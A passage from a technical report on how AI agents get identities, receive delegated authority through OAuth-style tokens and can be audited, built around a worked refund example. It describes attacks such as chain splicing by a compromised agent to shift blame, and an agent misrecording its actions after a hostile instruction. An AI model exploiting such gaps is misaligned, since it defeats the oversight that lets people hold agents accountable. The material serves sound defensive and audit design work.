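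*Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026), another Internet-Draft, gives the registry a larger part in each transaction. In Ada's case the issuer consults the registry once, when it creates the token. Under AIP the agent signs its own tokens and the service checks them against the registry's records, so the registry must hold the agent's permissions, its delegation chain and any revocations. A principal, a service or a consortium may run the registry.

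The service must query the registry for every sensitive operation and refuse the request if it gets no answer. For routine operations, it can use a published revocation list, which the registry must update within 15 minutes. If refunds counted as routine, agent-17's five-minute token could expire before a suspension appeared on the list.

Singla requires every delegation chain to start with a verifiable principal, but the strength of the proof depends on how sensitive the operation is. Sensitive operations call for an identifier based on a web domain, so the bank could see that the agent's principal is whoever controls shop.example. For routine operations, the identifier can be just a public key. Two actions with the same key probably have the same principal, but the key doesn't show who that is.

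AgentMesh requires a human sponsor for every agent because an agent cannot be held to account, but the rule is weak in practice. The specification requires the sponsor's email address to contain an "@", while the field that records whether anyone has verified the sponsor is optional and defaults to false. Microsoft recommends verifying the sponsor before an agent's trust score, a running measure of its behaviour, rises above the standard band. New agents start with 500 points out of 1,000, which is within that band. Under the default settings, that score is enough for the system to permit most actions, so an agent whose sponsor is `nobody@example` could start work straight away.

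| Arrangement | Who vouches for the owner | Who can remove or disable the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Company directory | The employer, from its staff records | The employer's administrators |
| Competing registrars (Drake) | Nobody has to; the registrar vouches for the device | Nobody can remove the identity, but a registry can withdraw its device link or public name |
| Registry consulted when a service checks a token (Singla) | Control of a web domain for sensitive operations; a bare key may do for routine ones | Anyone with authority to sign a revocation, once the registry publishes it |
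| Human sponsor (Microsoft) | The organisation that runs the system, if it chooses to verify the email address | That organisation |

### National schemes in China and Estonia

China released its first national standards for connecting AI agents in June 2026. The standards are meant to cut costs and improve security so that more businesses will use agents, according to Cao's *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (2026). Anews' *China designing identity management system for AI agents* (2026) describes the State Administration for Market Regulation's plans for a "closed-loop system" to manage the identities of all AI agents.

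*China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports that agents in key industries received more than 2,000 identity codes at a conference in Beijing in July. The scheme's seven standards are still voluntary. *「AI」にID 中国初のインテリジェントエージェント相互接続標準体系が発表* (CGTN Japanese, 2026) numbers them GB/Z 185-2026, and China uses the prefix GB/Z for guidance documents. Both reports come from state media and describe the scheme's benefits rather than how it works. Lin and Zhang call each code unique and traceable, but do not specify whether it leads to the agent's developer, operator or user.

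Estonia announced its plan in the same month that China released its standards. Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed an advisory council's proposal to give agents an "AI personal identification code" (ERR News, *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents*, 2026). A person or company could use the code to set a financial limit for an agent, or to let it view data, prepare a document or draw up a payment. Michal hoped Estonia would be the first country with official digital identities for agents, though China's codes probably came first.

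China's standards address the problem that agents from different manufacturers can't work together or trace one another's identities. Estonia's plan addresses a different problem. According to Bug's *Estonija prva u svijetu uvodi digitalni ID za AI agente*, an agent there can currently act only by using a person's whole digital identity. Bug adds that Michal gave no starting date and didn't explain who would answer for an agent's mistake.

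Ilves (2026), in *Built for Delegation*, a personal account of the public discussions, describes Estonia's plan for agents as an extension of the systems that Estonians already use to prove their identity and delegate authority. He rejects the suggestion in some headlines that Estonia would give agents legal rights. If his description is right, Estonia would have an advantage over most company registries, because the state already identifies its residents and could check an agent's owner against an official record.

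### Directories that advertise agents

A directory of agents helps a customer or another agent find one that can do a job, such as booking a hotel. Its entries list each agent's skills and address, often as described by whoever offers the agent, and may not name a verified owner or show whether the agent has been suspended. The catalogues of tools that South calls MCP registries are directories of this kind. An auditor who found agent-17 in such a directory would learn that somebody had advertised it, but not who was responsible for it.

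China's standards cover capability descriptions and discovery separately from identity codes and identity management. According to the IETF notes, the OAuth group has considered leaving discovery to a proposed group called DAWN. The same organisation can run both a discovery list and an identity registry, and Drake proposes that registry operators provide a lookup service alongside the identity database. When one organisation runs both, the auditor has to check which fields the operator verified and which the agent's provider supplied.

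### Should there be one authoritative registry?

If everybody accepted a single registry, a bank that received a request from an unfamiliar agent would know where to look it up. An owner could disable a rogue agent everywhere with one change, and an operator with a record of fraud could not simply enrol again elsewhere under a new name.

At a webinar in November 2026, Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, advised government services to accept only verifiable agents and to keep a register of trusted ones, according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*. Each service could keep its own register, which would be more modest than a single registry. Eichholtzer also said existing systems are strong at authenticating the person who approves an action but weak at proving that someone may represent a company. A single registry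 would have the same weakness whenever a company owned the agent.

The main objection to a central registry is the power it gives its operator. Biometric Update's *Indicio* reports this argument from Trevor Butterworth, whose company sells portable digital credentials as an alternative. He says the operator would see every booking a customer's agent made and could charge for every check, and an outage would stop the agent from working. He concedes that a central list lets an airline shut off the agent in one place.

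Butterworth has a commercial interest in the argument, but it is sound for any registry that services must query each time. Singla's revocation list avoids much of the problem because a service can download the whole list without revealing which agent it is dealing with, though the list may be 15 minutes out of date. Eichholtzer describes another option, in which the agent carries signed evidence of its authority that a service can check offline. Portable credentials like these still depend on a central decision about whose signatures to accept.

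A dominant registry could also exclude people. If banks and shops dealt only with registered agents, a developer who couldn't meet the entry requirements would lose access to all of them. Drake proposes letting registrars compete and admitting agents without special hardware at a lower level of trust, though a service could still refuse agents at that level. Businesses already block agents without using a registry. United Airlines said in November that it would block unauthorised third-party agents after unintended purchases and account changes. A registry might let the airline block only the agents that cause trouble.

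False entries are harder to deal with. *How to Count AIs* points out that people who might be liable for an agent have a reason to make it hard to trace, much as some businesses hide behind layers of subsidiaries. A central registry would make a false owner more convincing, because every service would rely on the same entry. If registrars compete instead, dishonest operators could choose whichever one checks least. Drake relies on the future governance authority to set minimum standards.

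Owner checks would help under either arrangement, but they vary so much that a field marked "verified" means little by itself. The entry should also record who checked the owner, when and how. The auditor could then tell whether somebody had matched user-2040 to a staff record or only confirmed that an email address worked.

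## How is authority passed from a person to an agent and its sub-agents?

Suppose agent-17 reads the customer's message and checks the return, then starts a sub-agent, pay-9, whose only job is to send payments. Ada approved a refund by agent-17 and doesn't know pay-9 exists. To send the refund, pay-9 needs some of Ada's authority, which agent-17 has to pass on in a way an auditor can trace.

### Impersonation and delegation

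The issuer could give pay-9 a token that identifies only Ada. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), the standard published as RFC 8693, calls this impersonation. The payment system treats whoever presents the token as Ada, so it can't distinguish pay-9 from her. In delegation, the token identifies both Ada and the agent acting for her.

Impersonation is still safer than sharing a password, because the issuer can limit the token to one refund or a few minutes. It also suits older services designed for one user per token. But the payment log contains only Ada's name. The issuer may be able to identify pay-9 as the requester, but the standard doesn't require any part of the system to detect impersonation. If a service accepts impersonation tokens, an entry with Ada's name shows that somebody had her authority, and the auditor needs other evidence that she acted herself.

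### An early design with three linked tokens

In January 2025, South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed a delegation design specifically for AI agents. Ada would log in to an OpenID provider, a service that confirms people's identities to other sites, and register agent-17 there. The design links three tokens:

- The user's ID token identifies Ada. The provider signs it, as it does for an ordinary login.
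- The agent-ID token identifies agent-17 and can describe its capabilities and limitations.
- The delegation token states what agent-17 may do for Ada and when that permission ends. Ada signs it herself.

The delegation token refers to the other two tokens, for example by containing a digest of each, so nobody can attach Ada's approval to a different agent without invalidating her signature. Any service that trusts the provider can check all three tokens.

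South and colleagues also propose that a language model translate Ada's instruction into a scope, written as structured rules for her to review. They regard plain language as too ambiguous to enforce. They recommend basing the rules on resources, such as order 8841, because a system can list resources more easily than it can define a task like "sort out the return". Too many approval requests would defeat the purpose of the review, since people start to approve them without reading.

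The design requires Ada to have a signing key, which an ordinary login doesn't give her. *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar, 2026) uses her face instead. The system combines a fresh face scan with the agent's identifier and scope to make a delegation token. An identity provider that holds Ada's face data can recover the identifier and scope only if the scan matches. On a standard set of face images, the system accepted 96% of genuine matches and no false ones, so about one genuine approval in 25 would fail. If agent-17 created pay-9 halfway through the task, pay-9 would have to ask Ada for another scan. Benjamin and colleagues suggest limiting such requests to critical tasks.

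South and colleagues' three tokens connect one person to one agent. Much of the later work deals with longer chains, mainly in two ways. Either an issuer creates a new token for each agent, or an agent narrows the scope of its token and passes it on.

### When an issuer creates each new token

In token exchange, an agent trades one token for another. For Ada's refund it could work like this:

1. Agent-17 passes its refund token, t-5520, to pay-9.
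2. Pay-9 authenticates to the issuer. It sends t-5520 as the subject token, which identifies the person it wants to act for, and its own credential as the actor token.
3. The issuer checks both tokens, applies its policy and creates a new token, t-5521.

Suppose the issuer lists agent-17 as the actor in t-5520, using the `act` field. In simplified form, the token before the exchange is:

```
{
  "jti": "t-5520",
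  "sub": "user-3107",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-17" },
  "aud": "payments.shop.example",
  "exp": "10:05:00",
  "max_amount": "50.00"
}
```

After the exchange, pay-9 has this one:

```
{
  "jti": "t-5521",
  "sub": "user-3107",
  "act": {
    "sub": "pay-9",
    "act": { "sub": "agent-17" }
  },
  "aud": "payments.shop.example",
  "exp": "10:03:00",
  "max_amount": "42.00"
}
```

The outer `act` contains the current actor, pay-9, and the inner one contains agent-17, which had the authority before. The limit has fallen from €50 to €42 because the customer paid no return postage.

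*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* (Chhaya, 2026) quotes the standard's rule that a service must base access decisions only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". The payment system can therefore consider Ada and pay-9, but it can't use agent-17's presence in the chain as a reason to refuse the refund. If the shop suspended agent-17 at 10:01, the issuer would have to detect the suspension before it created t-5521.

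An issuer can follow the standard and still leave the agents out of the new token. The actor token is optional, and Jones and colleagues omit it from their worked example. Even when the issuer receives one, it can decide whether the new token identifies both parties. The exchange also creates no lasting link between the tokens. Extending t-5520 later would not affect t-5521, and revoking t-5520 would affect t-5521 only if the issuer had arranged for that.

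The issuer should also tie t-5521 to pay-9's private key, just as t-5520 works only with agent-17's. A post on McGuinness's blog, *standardize act across assertion grants and jwt access tokens*, warns that an issuer can silently drop a key restriction when it turns one credential into another. The new token would then be a bearer token, which anyone holding it could use.

Transaction tokens apply the same approach inside a company. Pay-9's request might pass through the shop's gateway, a fraud check and a ledger before any money moves. If each system forwarded t-5521, they would all hold a token that could make the refund. Instead, the gateway exchanges t-5521 for a transaction token, which the internal systems pass along unchanged, so each can log the same transaction identifier.

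In *AIP*, which proposes a rival design, Prakash (2026) objects that the separate draft adding agent information to transaction tokens has no rules for narrowing the scope. The last system in the chain therefore receives the same authority as the first.

The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, another IETF draft, carries authority from one company's systems to another's when both accept the same login provider. Suppose agent-17 has to book a courier to collect the kettle, and the shop's staff sign in to the courier's website through the shop's login provider. The exchange would have three steps:

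1. Agent-17 sends the provider proof of Ada's login and requests a grant addressed to the courier's issuer.
2. The provider checks that the shop's administrators allow agent-17 to use the courier for Ada. It then signs a short-lived grant that identifies Ada and agent-17.
3. Agent-17 presents the grant to the courier's issuer, which applies its own rules and creates an access token for the courier's service.

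Ada doesn't see an approval screen at the courier, because her administrators have already set the policy. The auditor now has to find two issuance events, one at the login provider and one at the courier, and needs a way to match them.

McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications don't represent the actor consistently across assertion grants, access tokens and transaction tokens. His draft proposes common rules. Until issuers adopt common rules, an auditor tracing a refund across all three may have to look for the agent's name in a different place each time.

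### Chains that issuers drop or join wrongly

A token produced by token exchange can keep a record of the original chain of authority, although the standard doesn't guarantee it. Token t-5521, for example, contains both agents. Prakash is therefore wrong to claim that the new token has no such record. Like Prakash, Dalugoda (2026) proposes an alternative to token exchange in *HDP*, but acknowledges that the standard supports nested actors.

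Even when the issuer provides the record, it contains little detail. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* that `act` captures only the identity of each actor. For example, t-5521 does not show that agent-17 had a limit of €50 or when it handed the task to pay-9. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) add in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending or checking the chain. One issuer might keep the full list while another keeps only the latest actor. If the same agent exchanges a token several times, issuers may also differ on whether to list it once or each time. Prasad and colleagues propose six profiles so that issuers and services can agree how much of the chain to disclose and whether the service can verify it.

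The issuer signs the token as a whole, but nobody signs the individual delegation steps inside the `act` claim. According to IETF's *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026), a service therefore has to trust that the latest issuer preserved the chain accurately.

Chhaya describes how a chain can be wrong even when every issuer is honest. The issuer checks the subject token and the actor token separately, and the standard doesn't require it to check that they belong to the same task. A compromised agent could combine Ada's token with the credential of an agent working on somebody else's task, such as the shop's payroll agent. The issuer would then sign a token recording that Ada's authority passed from agent-17 to the payroll agent, although Ada's task never involved payroll. An auditor who relied on that token would investigate the wrong agent.

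The attacker must already have a usable token from Ada, so the splice matters mainly if the payroll agent can do things that agent-17 can't, or if the attacker wants to shift the blame. Chhaya includes cases where the other agent cooperates. The chain is then arguably accurate, because agent-17 did pass the authority on, and the fault is that nobody authorised it to. The chain is false only if the attacker used the payroll agent's credential without that agent's involvement.

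Chhaya worked from the text of the standard, with help from AI tools, and doesn't report a test against any product. Chhaya cites a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID login system as a real case. That flaw came from unsigned tokens and a missing check on which customer each token belonged to, so it doesn't show that anyone has spliced a chain in practice.

Chhaya argues that even if earlier actors are only informational, companies will use their names in audits, where a false name can put the blame on the wrong party. Unsigned steps could also be defended on privacy grounds, since they let a company remove the names of internal agents, but an outsider then can't distinguish a legitimate removal from a splice. Chhaya suggests replacing each removed name with a signed notice that something is missing.

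The most direct fix is a field called `may_act`, which lists who may take over a token. The issuer would refuse the payroll agent because it isn't on the list for t-5520. But it would also refuse pay-9 unless pay-9 was listed when t-5520 was created, which would require knowing in advance that agent-17 would start that sub-agent. Separately signed receipts for each step would work better when agents appear halfway through a task. So would the digests in *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)* (Coetzee, 2026), a draft unrelated to the IETF's transaction tokens. Each delegated token in that draft contains a digest of the exact token it came from, so nobody can attach it to a different parent.

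### When the holder narrows the token itself

Prakash's alternative, the Agent Identity Protocol, doesn't involve the issuer in each handover. It is unrelated to Singla's registry-based design of the same name. Its invocation-bound capability tokens consist of a series of signed blocks. The protocol uses an ordinary signed JWT for a single agent. For a chain of agents, it uses Biscuit, one of the formats that let a holder make a more restricted copy of a token.

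For the refund, the shop's approval system signs a starting block on Ada's behalf. This block sets the scope, a spending limit, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations. Agent-17 then appends a block that names pay-9, sets narrower limits and gives a reason for the handover. Agent-17 signs this block with its own key and sends the token to pay-9, which presents the whole series of blocks to the payment system.

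Pay-9 can't remove agent-17's block to recover the wider limits. In Biscuit, whoever adds a block also creates a new temporary key for adding the next one. Pay-9 receives only the newest key, and it would need an earlier one to make a valid token without agent-17's block.

The payment system checks every signature and then tests the refund against all the blocks together. It doesn't need to contact the issuer. The issuer has no record of pay-9, so an auditor can trace the chain only if somebody keeps the contents of the blocks. Prakash's token can be replayed until it expires, so the log shouldn't hold it in usable form.

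When pay-9 finishes, it can append a final block with a digest of the result and the cost. This is pay-9's own account of its work. Agent-17 or an outside checker can add a signature to confirm it, but the protocol doesn't require that.

#### The rule for narrowing authority

Each delegation should pass on no more authority than the giver held. If A(t) is the set of actions that token t permits, and an agent uses t to create a new token t′, the rule is

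A(t′) ⊆ A(t)

Every action that the new token permits must also be one that the old token permits. Coetzee specifies how to test this for each type of limit. A number in the new token can't be higher than in the old one, a list can't contain anything extra, and text must match exactly. The new token can't expire later than the old one. Agent-17 might try to create either of these tokens for pay-9:

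| Limit | Agent-17 holds | Valid token for pay-9 | Invalid token for pay-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Refund | Refund | Refund |
| Order | 8841 | 8841 | 8841 |
| Maximum amount | €50 | €42 | €42 |
| Expiry | 10:05:00 | 10:03:00 | 10:10:00 |

A token breaks the rule if any one of its limits is wider than agent-17's. The invalid token has a lower spending limit, but it would permit a refund at 10:08, after agent-17's authority has ended.

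If agent-17's block for pay-9 doesn't include an amount, a service that reads only that block will find no maximum. Coetzee therefore requires the service to apply every limit in the chain, so the original €50 limit still holds.

The service must also be able to interpret the limits. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, the proposal with the holiday-planning agents, notes that how to check whether one permission is narrower than another depends on the field. Its agents first receive authority to hold seats and rooms, and later to pay for them. A program that compares labels can't determine whether "hold a seat" is part of "book a seat" unless the airline has defined the relationship.

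The subset rule limits each token but not their total. Agent-17 could give pay-9 and another sub-agent a limit of €42 each. Both tokens would be valid, but together they would permit €84 in refunds, though Ada approved at most €50. In the holiday proposal, the coordinating agent gives the flight agent $1,500 of its $5,000 budget. The subset rule alone would let it give $5,000 to each of its four sub-agents, or $20,000 in total. Prakash acknowledges that his budgets only cap individual tokens, and he leaves total spending to the software that runs the agents. For Ada's refund, the payment system would have to count every use against her original approval, whichever sub-agent's token it received.

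#### What Prakash tested

Prakash built the protocol in Python and Rust and ran these tests on one Apple computer:

| Test | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a chain | 100 runs at each length, from no delegations to five | Less than 0.75 milliseconds on average; each delegation added 340–380 bytes |
| Calling a tool over a local web connection | 100 runs with each type of token and 100 without authentication | 0.30 milliseconds without authentication, 0.48 with a chained token |
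| One agent delegating to another, both using Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 runs | The protocol took 2.35 of 2,749 milliseconds, or 0.086% |
| Attempts to widen a token's limits | 100 attempts | Both versions refused all of them |
| Six types of attack | 100 attempts of each | The protocol refused all 600; ordinary signed JWTs stopped four of the six types |

The speed results are convincing for a small set-up. The language models took more than a thousand times as long as the token checks, so even much slower checks would hardly delay an agent. Prakash didn't test the protocol across real networks or under sustained load.

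The attack results are weaker evidence than the total of 600 suggests. A signature check gives the same answer each time it receives the same kind of invalid token, so repeating each attack 100 times adds little to the six basic tests. Prakash also chose the attacks, and the two that ordinary JWTs missed break rules that ordinary JWTs don't have: a limit on the number of delegations and a requirement to give a reason for each one. An agent could satisfy the second rule by writing "task" as its reason. Prakash lists a comparison with a real OAuth 2.1 system as a next step, which would be a fairer test of whether his design improves on token exchange.

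### Recording Ada's approval without enforcing it

In Dalugoda's Human Delegation Provenance (HDP) protocol, a record of the person's approval travels with the task. An HDP token for the refund would identify Ada and the session and include her intent in plain language, such as "refund the kettle on order 8841". It could also list the tools the agents may use and the maximum number of handovers. The issuer signs the token at the start, so nobody can later change what Ada approved without invalidating the signature.

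Each agent that handles the task then adds an entry, called a hop, with its identifier, the time and a summary of what it intends to do. The signature on each hop covers the original signature and every earlier hop. Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session identifier can check the record offline.

The protocol doesn't compare the agents' actions with Ada's words. If pay-9 sent the customer €420, the HDP token would remain valid, and the auditor would find the error by comparing the intent with the payment log. Dalugoda leaves enforcement to other software, so the shop would still need a scope token to stop the payment. It could use HDP to keep a record of the instruction behind the payment.

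In version 0.1 of the protocol, all signatures use the issuer's key so, as Dalugoda notes, a signed hop shows that the issuer recorded it but not that pay-9 wrote it. This also weakens the claim that the system works offline. Agents can check the record offline, but to add a hop they must contact the issuer or have a copy of its key. An agent with the key could forge any entry. Dalugoda plans separate keys for agents in version 0.2.

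Dalugoda's claim that removing a hop makes the signatures fail is true for a hop in the middle, because later signatures cover it, but not for the last hop. No later signature covers that one, so the shortened record passes every check. Pay-9 could make the payment and pass on a record that ended with agent-17. The auditor would need the payment log, or another copy of the token, to find out that pay-9 was involved. Even a complete record can mislead, because an agent that has followed a hostile instruction may record a false summary of what it is doing without any intent to deceive.

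### Delegation across organisations

The courier in the earlier example trusted the shop's login provider before agent-17 made its request. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Parecki, Schwenkschuster and colleagues, 2026) generalises this arrangement to issuers in different organisations. One organisation's issuer creates a grant for the other's issuer, which exchanges it for a token of its own. In May 2026 a reviewer judged version 12 of the draft not ready. By version 13 the draft had reached a formal ballot, in which Talaulikar recorded no objection.

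Prior arrangements between companies work for regular business partners, but an agent comparing prices from 50 unfamiliar couriers can't rely on them, because its company has no arrangement with most of those couriers. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, argues that no widely deployed system lets a service independently check a delegation chain from an unfamiliar organisation and confirm that each step narrowed the authority. The draft lists ten requirements for such a system but doesn't choose a design.

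Reece distinguishes two problems that a new courier would face. It has to obtain the shop's public key, which the shop can publish on its website. It also has to confirm that shop.example belongs to the business it claims to be. No automatic lookup can settle that completely, so the courier has to make a judgement the first time. If the shop signs each new key with the old one, the courier doesn't have to repeat that judgement for every parcel.

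Reece also wants the courier to be able to decide on each request without contacting the shop, since such calls have the same drawbacks as querying a central registry every time. Without these calls, the courier has a harder time learning promptly that the shop has withdrawn a permission, so Reece asks for a fixed limit on how old the courier's information may be.

A service needs to check the person's authority as well as the agent's. Suppose pay-9 may make refunds in general, but Ada may refund only orders from her own region. If the payment system checks only pay-9, somebody could trick the agent into refunding an order that Ada may not refund. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Giving pay-9 all of Ada's access would create a different risk, because anyone who took control of the agent would gain that access too. Reece's solution allows an action only when both the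 agent's authority and the person's cover it.

That check works only if nobody can swap Ada for another principal along the chain. In Coetzee's draft, every token in the chain contains the same coded reference to the person who approved the task, and the service must reject the chain if the reference changes by even one byte. The reference doesn't reveal the person's name. The draft doesn't cover how the issuer first establishes who she is.

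Some actions need a person's approval just before they happen, whatever authority the agent already has. The shop might require a manager to confirm any refund above €500. Under Reece's requirements, this condition must be passed on with the delegated authority, and a sub-agent may make it stricter but can't remove it. The manager's approval must apply to one exact action and work only once. The approval can prove which details the system committed to showing her, but not whether she understood them.

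All these checks assume that the agent has no other way to act. If pay-9 made the refund through Ada's logged-in browser session, the chain from Ada to pay-9 would still be valid, but the refund would not have used it. The shop can prevent this by keeping Ada's sessions and passwords off the machines that run agents.

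## How does an auditor trace an action back to the token's issuance?

Suppose the shop's accountants pick out the refund on order 8841 in a routine check and ask an auditor who authorised it. Pay-9 sent the money at 10:02:10 on 5 October 2026. It used token t-5521, which the issuer had created from agent-17's token, t-5520. The auditor works backwards from the payment to the people who authorised it by matching values that appear in more than one record.

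### The five links

In simplified form, the records are:

```
PAYMENT SYSTEM
10:02:10  actor=pay-9  on_behalf_of=user-3107  token=t-5521
          action=refund  order=8841  amount=42.00  result=ok

ISSUER
10:01:40  issued=t-5521  from=t-5520  actor=pay-9
          max=42.00  expires=10:03:00
10:00:00  issued=t-5520  grant=g-604  sub=user-3107
          client=agent-17  max=50.00  expires=10:05:00

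APPROVALS
09:59:48  grant=g-604  principal=user-3107  client=agent-17
          shown="Refund order 8841, up to EUR 50.00"  answer=yes

REGISTRY (as of 5 October)
pay-9     parent=agent-17   status=active
agent-17  owner=user-2040   status=active

STAFF DIRECTORY (as of 5 October)
user-2040  customer-service manager
```

| Link | Matching fields | Who holds the records |
|---|---|---|
| Action record to token identifier | `order=8841` and `token=t-5521` in the same entry | The payment system's operator |
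| Token identifier to issuance event | `token` in the payment log, `issued` in the issuer's log | The payment system's operator and the issuer |
| Issuance event to Ada's grant | `grant` in both records | The issuer, or a separate approval system |
| Grant to registry entry | `client` in the grant, the agent's name in the registry | The registry's operator |
| Registry entry to responsible person | `owner` in the registry, the account number in the directory | The shop's personnel department |

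The auditor finds order 8841 in the payment system's log and takes the token identifier, t-5521, from the entry. She needs this log because pay-9's log would contain only pay-9's account of what it did. She then looks up t-5521 in the issuer's log. If the shop accepts tokens from several issuers, she also has to match the issuer's name, since two of them might have used the same identifier.

Pay-9 got its token by exchange, so the issuance event for t-5521 leads to an earlier one, for t-5520. The `from` field that connects them is the shop's own addition. Without that field, the auditor could still learn from the token's nested `act` field that authority passed from agent-17 to pay-9. But if Ada had approved several refunds that morning, the auditor couldn't tell which approval pay-9 had relied on.

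A matching identifier shows only that two records refer to the same token, so the auditor also compares their contents. The payment at 10:02:10 was made between the token's issue and expiry. The amount is within both limits, and the order number is the one Ada saw when she approved the refund. If pay-9 had refunded €48, every identifier would still match and the trace would still lead to Ada, but the payment would have exceeded the €42 limit in t-5521.

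One company holds all these records in Ada's case, but when agent-17 books the courier, the records are split between two. The courier has the action record and the issuance event for its own access token, while the shop has Ada's grant and the registry entry. An auditor at the courier could establish that the shop's login provider had vouched for agent-17, but she would have to ask the shop what Ada had approved.

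### Why logs keep an identifier or a hash

Anyone who finds a complete bearer token in a log can use it until it expires, whereas the identifier t-5521 can't authorise a refund. Support staff, outside monitoring firms and backup systems often have copies of a company's logs. Microsoft's *Token theft playbook* warns that a thief can replay a stolen token even if the user passed multifactor authentication, a login that requires a second proof such as a code from a phone.

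For an opaque token, the log can store a hash instead, which is a short string of fixed length computed from the token. The same token always produces the same hash, so the auditor can match entries, but nobody can feasibly recover a long random token from its hash. Hashing would not protect a four-digit code, because an attacker could hash all 10,000 possible codes and compare the results.

Logging both the identifier and a hash of each signed token helps auditors detect forgeries. If a forger copied the identifier t-5521 into a fake token, the fake's hash would still differ from the one in the issuer's log. However, the issuer and the payment system must hash exactly the same text. If only one of them includes the word "Bearer", which can precede the token in a web request, their hashes won't match.

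The payment system should also record which of the issuer's keys it used to check the token's signature, because an auditor can't recheck the signature months later with only an identifier or a hash.

### A proposed standard for audit records

The shop's logs use its own field names, and the courier would probably use different ones. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes common records that different organisations could match. In one example, a traveller asks her agent for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. To claim her money back, she has to find out which of the three agents went wrong.

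In this design, each party records its own part of the task and passes on a small set of identifiers called the audit context. A token can carry the context in a field called `audit`. For t-5520 it might be:

```
"audit": {
  "trace_id": "trace-71",
  "parent_id": "int-001",
  "delegation_chain": ["user-3107", "agent-17"]
}
```

The trace identifier is the same in every record of the task. The parent identifier points to the event that led to this one, here Ada's instruction. The delegation chain lists the parties that authority has passed through. Systems could also send the context in HTTP headers, the lines of data that accompany a web request.

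The draft has four types of record. An interaction record holds what the user and the agent said to each other, including approvals. A delegation record identifies who gave authority to whom, with the scope and any limits, and an action record describes an operation such as the refund. An authorisation transition record captures a change in permissions over time. Three of these would cover the refund:

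```
int-001  interaction  Ada asks for the refund
del-002  delegation   agent-17 to pay-9, max 42.00   parent=int-001
act-003  action       pay-9 refunds 42.00            parent=del-002
```

The auditor can also use the audit context, following the parent identifiers from act-003 up to Ada's instruction. This works even if the issuer has lost its log. But the parent identifiers show the order of events and don't identify the token that authorised each one. If pay-9 held two tokens during the task, both could have the same trace identifier.

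Kühlewind and Birkholz list as future work a standard action record that would refer to the token that authorised the action. Their sample action record includes the scope and expiry time but no token identifier, and two tokens could have the same scope and expiry time.

The samples contain other discrepancies. The sample token has the agent as its subject, although the text says the subject should be the user. In the sample delegation record, an agent gives a sub-agent permission to send email, while the other samples show only calendar permissions. The user's approval for writing to the calendar comes two minutes after the action that needed it. Kühlewind and Birkholz present the samples as illustrations with placeholder names, so these are probably slips, but an auditor who found them in a real trace would have to investigate each one.

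The draft is also unclear about who writes the action record. One passage assigns it to the agent, while another describes a record from the point where the action took effect, which would normally be the service. This matters because Kühlewind and Birkholz don't trust the agent, whose behaviour the auditor is examining. They want the services' own records to corroborate the rest. They acknowledge that their design can't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if the operators of all the systems collude.

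The draft is an individual proposal with no formal standing at the IETF. In May 2026, Kühlewind requested a session at an IETF meeting aimed at forming a working group (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft supported the request. Fossati saw considerable overlap with existing groups, including those for OAuth and for the identity of running software (*New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, 2026). The IETF declined the request on 6 July. The request's document history gives no reason, so it is unclear whether Fossati's objection affected the decision.

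Flanagan reports that an AUDIT session nevertheless took place at IETF 127 in San Francisco in November. It was a "birds of a feather" session, which lets people discuss possible new work but doesn't itself create a working group. It is unclear what the participants decided.

### Microsoft Entra's token identifiers

Microsoft's cloud services already connect actions to tokens. Entra, the company's login system, puts a unique token identifier called `uti` in every access token. It also uses a session identifier, `sid`, which is the same in every token that comes from one interactive login. Microsoft lists five logs that contain both values, under different names:

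| Log | Token identifier | Session identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Entra sign-ins | Unique Token Identifier | Session ID |
| Microsoft Graph activity | SignInActivityId | SessionId |
| Exchange Online (email) | UniqueTokenId | SessionID or AADSessionId |
| SharePoint Online (files) | UniqueTokenId | AADSessionId |
| Teams (messages and meetings) | UniqueTokenId | AADSessionId |

Suppose an agent reads a mailbox through Graph, the interface that programs use to reach Microsoft 365 data. The auditor takes the `SignInActivityId` from the Graph log and searches the sign-in log for the same value. The matching entry gives the account and time of the sign-in. If she suspects an attacker obtained several tokens from one login, she can search by session identifier instead and find the actions taken with all of them.

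Microsoft publishes a query that matches one user's Graph requests to sign-ins over the past four days. It searches five sign-in tables, including separate ones for people and applications. An auditor who searched only the table for people could miss an agent that had its own account.

The query also keeps any Graph request for which it finds no sign-in, leaving the sign-in columns empty. Empty columns can help the auditor find suspicious tokens, but they may have an innocent cause. The query covers the same four days in both logs, so a request near the start of the period may have used a token that Entra issued just before the period began. The auditor can avoid most of these false alarms by starting the sign-in search earlier, by at least the longest token lifetime.

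The trail generally ends at the sign-in entry, which shows that an account obtained a token but not what Ada asked the agent to do. The auditor has to find the record of her grant in another system. Microsoft warns that certain aggregated entries and entries from background processes in the Exchange Online log lack the identifiers, so some traces stop before they reach the sign-in.

### AWS role assumption and source identity

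In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on for a limited time. The caller sends an AssumeRole request, and AWS returns temporary credentials. CloudTrail, the AWS activity log, records this request, so its AssumeRole entry is the record of issuance.

AWS gives the example of John, a user in one account who takes on the role EC2-dev in another. Both accounts get an entry. In simplified form:

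```
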